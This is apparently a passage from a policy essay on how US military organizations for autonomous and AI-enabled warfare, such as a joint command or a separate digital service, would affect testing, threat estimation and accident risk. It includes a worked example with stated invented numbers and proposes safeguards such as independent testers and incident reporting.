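A command's effect on doctrine depends heavily on what its superiors reward. The planned American command is meant to speed up purchasing, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Pressure to deliver equipment quickly might also make forces quicker to attack in a crisis, but this is conjecture, because regional commanders would still run most operations.

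The evidence is better on budgets. US Space Command has asked for more weapons, and Inside Government Contracts points out that a permanent command for autonomous warfare would be a lasting source of "sustained demand". Steady orders help companies build factories, but they can also continue after the threat has changed. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, told Responsible Statecraft that a robotics command would face the usual pressure to expand its mission, and that many of its people and functions would continue elsewhere even if the headquarters closed. China's Strategic Support Force supports his last point, since its units remained after it was dissolved.

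A Senate official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a command would give the Pentagon "guardrails" as well as new powers, including over testing. With power over testing, the command would be judging its own purchases. There is no direct precedent for a command with this much control over so many kinds of equipment.

A joint command would give Congress one person to question after an accident, but that person might not have made the important decision. The command might have bought and tested a drone that an officer in another command used badly, and each could blame the other. South Korea's drone command is also a warning that a clear chain of command does not help when the people at the top want the wrong thing.

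### A separate service

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, has proposed a Digital Warfare Corps that would in effect be a new branch of the military, according to an article carried by George Washington University. The corps would supply people to a new Digital Command, which would replace Cyber Command and also take on electronic warfare and influence operations. The article argues that the Pentagon should treat sensors, AI and autonomous systems as a whole.

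An independent service is the form that would offer the best careers to people who understand software. If its leaders needed to show that it could win something by itself, the obvious claim would be that it could find targets and act before an enemy had time to respond. A doctrine built on that claim would reward attacking early, but past cases give only mixed support for the idea that independence makes doctrine more aggressive.

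The risk of inflated threats is probably greatest with a digital service, because it would have its own budget to defend and the best access to evidence about foreign AI, as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles. If nobody could verify its estimates, the overreaction in the earlier arms-race model could last much longer than it did in 1961.

The closest precedent for safety is Strategic Air Command, which had strict procedures and hidden near-disasters. Officers in a digital service might object to shutdown controls, as many officers once objected to electronic locks on nuclear weapons. They would have a point, since an enemy could try to trigger the controls.

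Pilots, sailors and infantry officers in the other services would still use AI every day, and they might understand it less well if most of the experts had moved to the new service.

### One faulty recommendation in two organizations

Suppose a software update merges two databases and puts the current date on some old entries. Ten buildings that once stored weapons now house clinics or families, but the map shows them as active depots. The numbers in this example are invented.

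In the first case, a central office sends the update to testers who do not work for the program. They try it on buildings whose history they know, including several that have changed use, and have a 70 percent chance of noticing the fault. If they find it, an official outside the program delays the release for two weeks while engineers fix it. If they miss it, ten false recommendations reach the headquarters that choose targets. The staff there catch four, and aircraft bomb the other six. On average, the fault leads to attacks on 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 buildings.

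In the second case, the update belongs to a command whose leaders want to use it within days. The command's own staff check that the software runs and finds targets quickly. They have little reason to look for buildings that have changed use, so their chance of noticing the fault is 20 percent. The average rises to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 buildings.

Both versions reach the headquarters labeled as having passed their tests. The staff cannot tell from the label whether a test was thorough or weak, and if they react as the West Point cadets did, the label will make them more willing to accept the recommendation. Human reviewers also have to catch each of the ten false targets separately, while one good test removes them all.

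Most of the difference comes from the testers. If the command sent its updates to the same outside testers and accepted the same delay, its average would also be 1.8. If the central office tested its own software in a hurry, its average would be 4.8.

After a mistaken attack, the command would hear from operators sooner than a central office, which might wait weeks for a report. It could also send a correction to every unit the same day. But the first report would go to the commander whose staff had approved the software.

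People could also die during the two-week delay if the old version misses missile launchers that the new one would have found. In this example, outside testing is worth the delay if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Officials could judge that better if they kept a record of what each version had missed.

### Protections that could work in any form

Independent testers need their own budget, access to the software and its data, and a superior who does not depend on the program's success. They also need the power to delay a release, or at least to require a senior official to sign any decision to overrule them. Independent testing takes time and scarce experts, some of whom would otherwise be improving the systems. As outsiders, the testers may also misunderstand how units use a tool, so they should watch units use it in exercises.

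Annett argues that legal and ethical limits work better when built into the software and command procedures than when applied through occasional outside reviews. A built-in limit acts at the moment of decision, which a review cannot do. But somebody still has to check that the limit works, and its designers are poorly suited to do that alone. Repeated tests make this checking more expensive, but Jensen and colleagues discovered how often the models changed their answers only because they asked each question five times.

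Rival estimates are the protection with the best historical support, mainly from the missile gap. At least two agencies with different interests could estimate what foreign militaries can do with AI and show officials where their estimates differ. This would duplicate some work, and leaders might pick the estimate they liked. The agencies would also need different evidence or methods. If they used the same AI model to analyze the same documents, they could agree because they had made the same mistake.

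Incident reports would let one unit learn from another's failure. They should cover near misses, such as a false target that a tired analyst caught by luck, because those are more common than disasters. American pilots can report many mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the agency that regulates them. A military could similarly send reports to an office that neither buys nor operates the systems, to protect the careers of the people who file them. The main drawback is that a collection of these reports would be valuable to an enemy, so the office might have to share the lessons widely and keep the details to a small group.

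Contact between the United States and China could help with the problem Payne built into his game, where one side sees an attack and the other knows it was an accident. If a navigation failure caused an autonomous American boat to ram a Chinese ship, American officials could quickly explain what had happened and how they were trying to prevent it from happening again. A useful precedent is the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose navies met regularly to discuss dangerous encounters, though officers then could usually tell who had been steering a ship.

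A government might lie about an accident, use the other side's explanation to learn about a weakness, or not answer at all. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials on the call would also need quick access to the facts. An American commander responsible for most drones might get them faster than an official who had to ask every service, which is one possible safety advantage of a joint command. It isn't publicly clear which Chinese organization could explain a failure in another force's software.

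### When delay is the greater danger

The case for moving quickly is strongest for a country already at war. Soldiers waiting for a better drone have to fight with what they have, and an enemy with faster targeting may kill them before the new drone has been tested. Delay in peacetime can also be dangerous if it leaves a military so far behind that an enemy expects an easy victory. And it would be unreasonable to require AI to be perfect when the people and databases it replaces also make mistakes.

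Elbaum and Panter also argue that the US government will use language models for planning regardless of what researchers recommend, so advice on safer use will do more good than warning against it. This is persuasive for tools that help staff compare options, but less so where a single error could start a war, because the fact that a system will probably be used does not make it safe enough for that job.

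The length of a test should therefore depend on how much damage a failure could do and how soon anyone would notice it. By that standard, cheap scouting drones need the shortest tests, and software that interprets missile warnings needs the longest.

In urgent cases, a senior official could approve a system before testing is complete, but only for a fixed period, such as 90 days. Outside testers would start work immediately, and the approval would lapse unless the official renewed it in writing after reading their results. The official could keep renewing it, but there would at least be a record of who had accepted the risk and what the testers had found.
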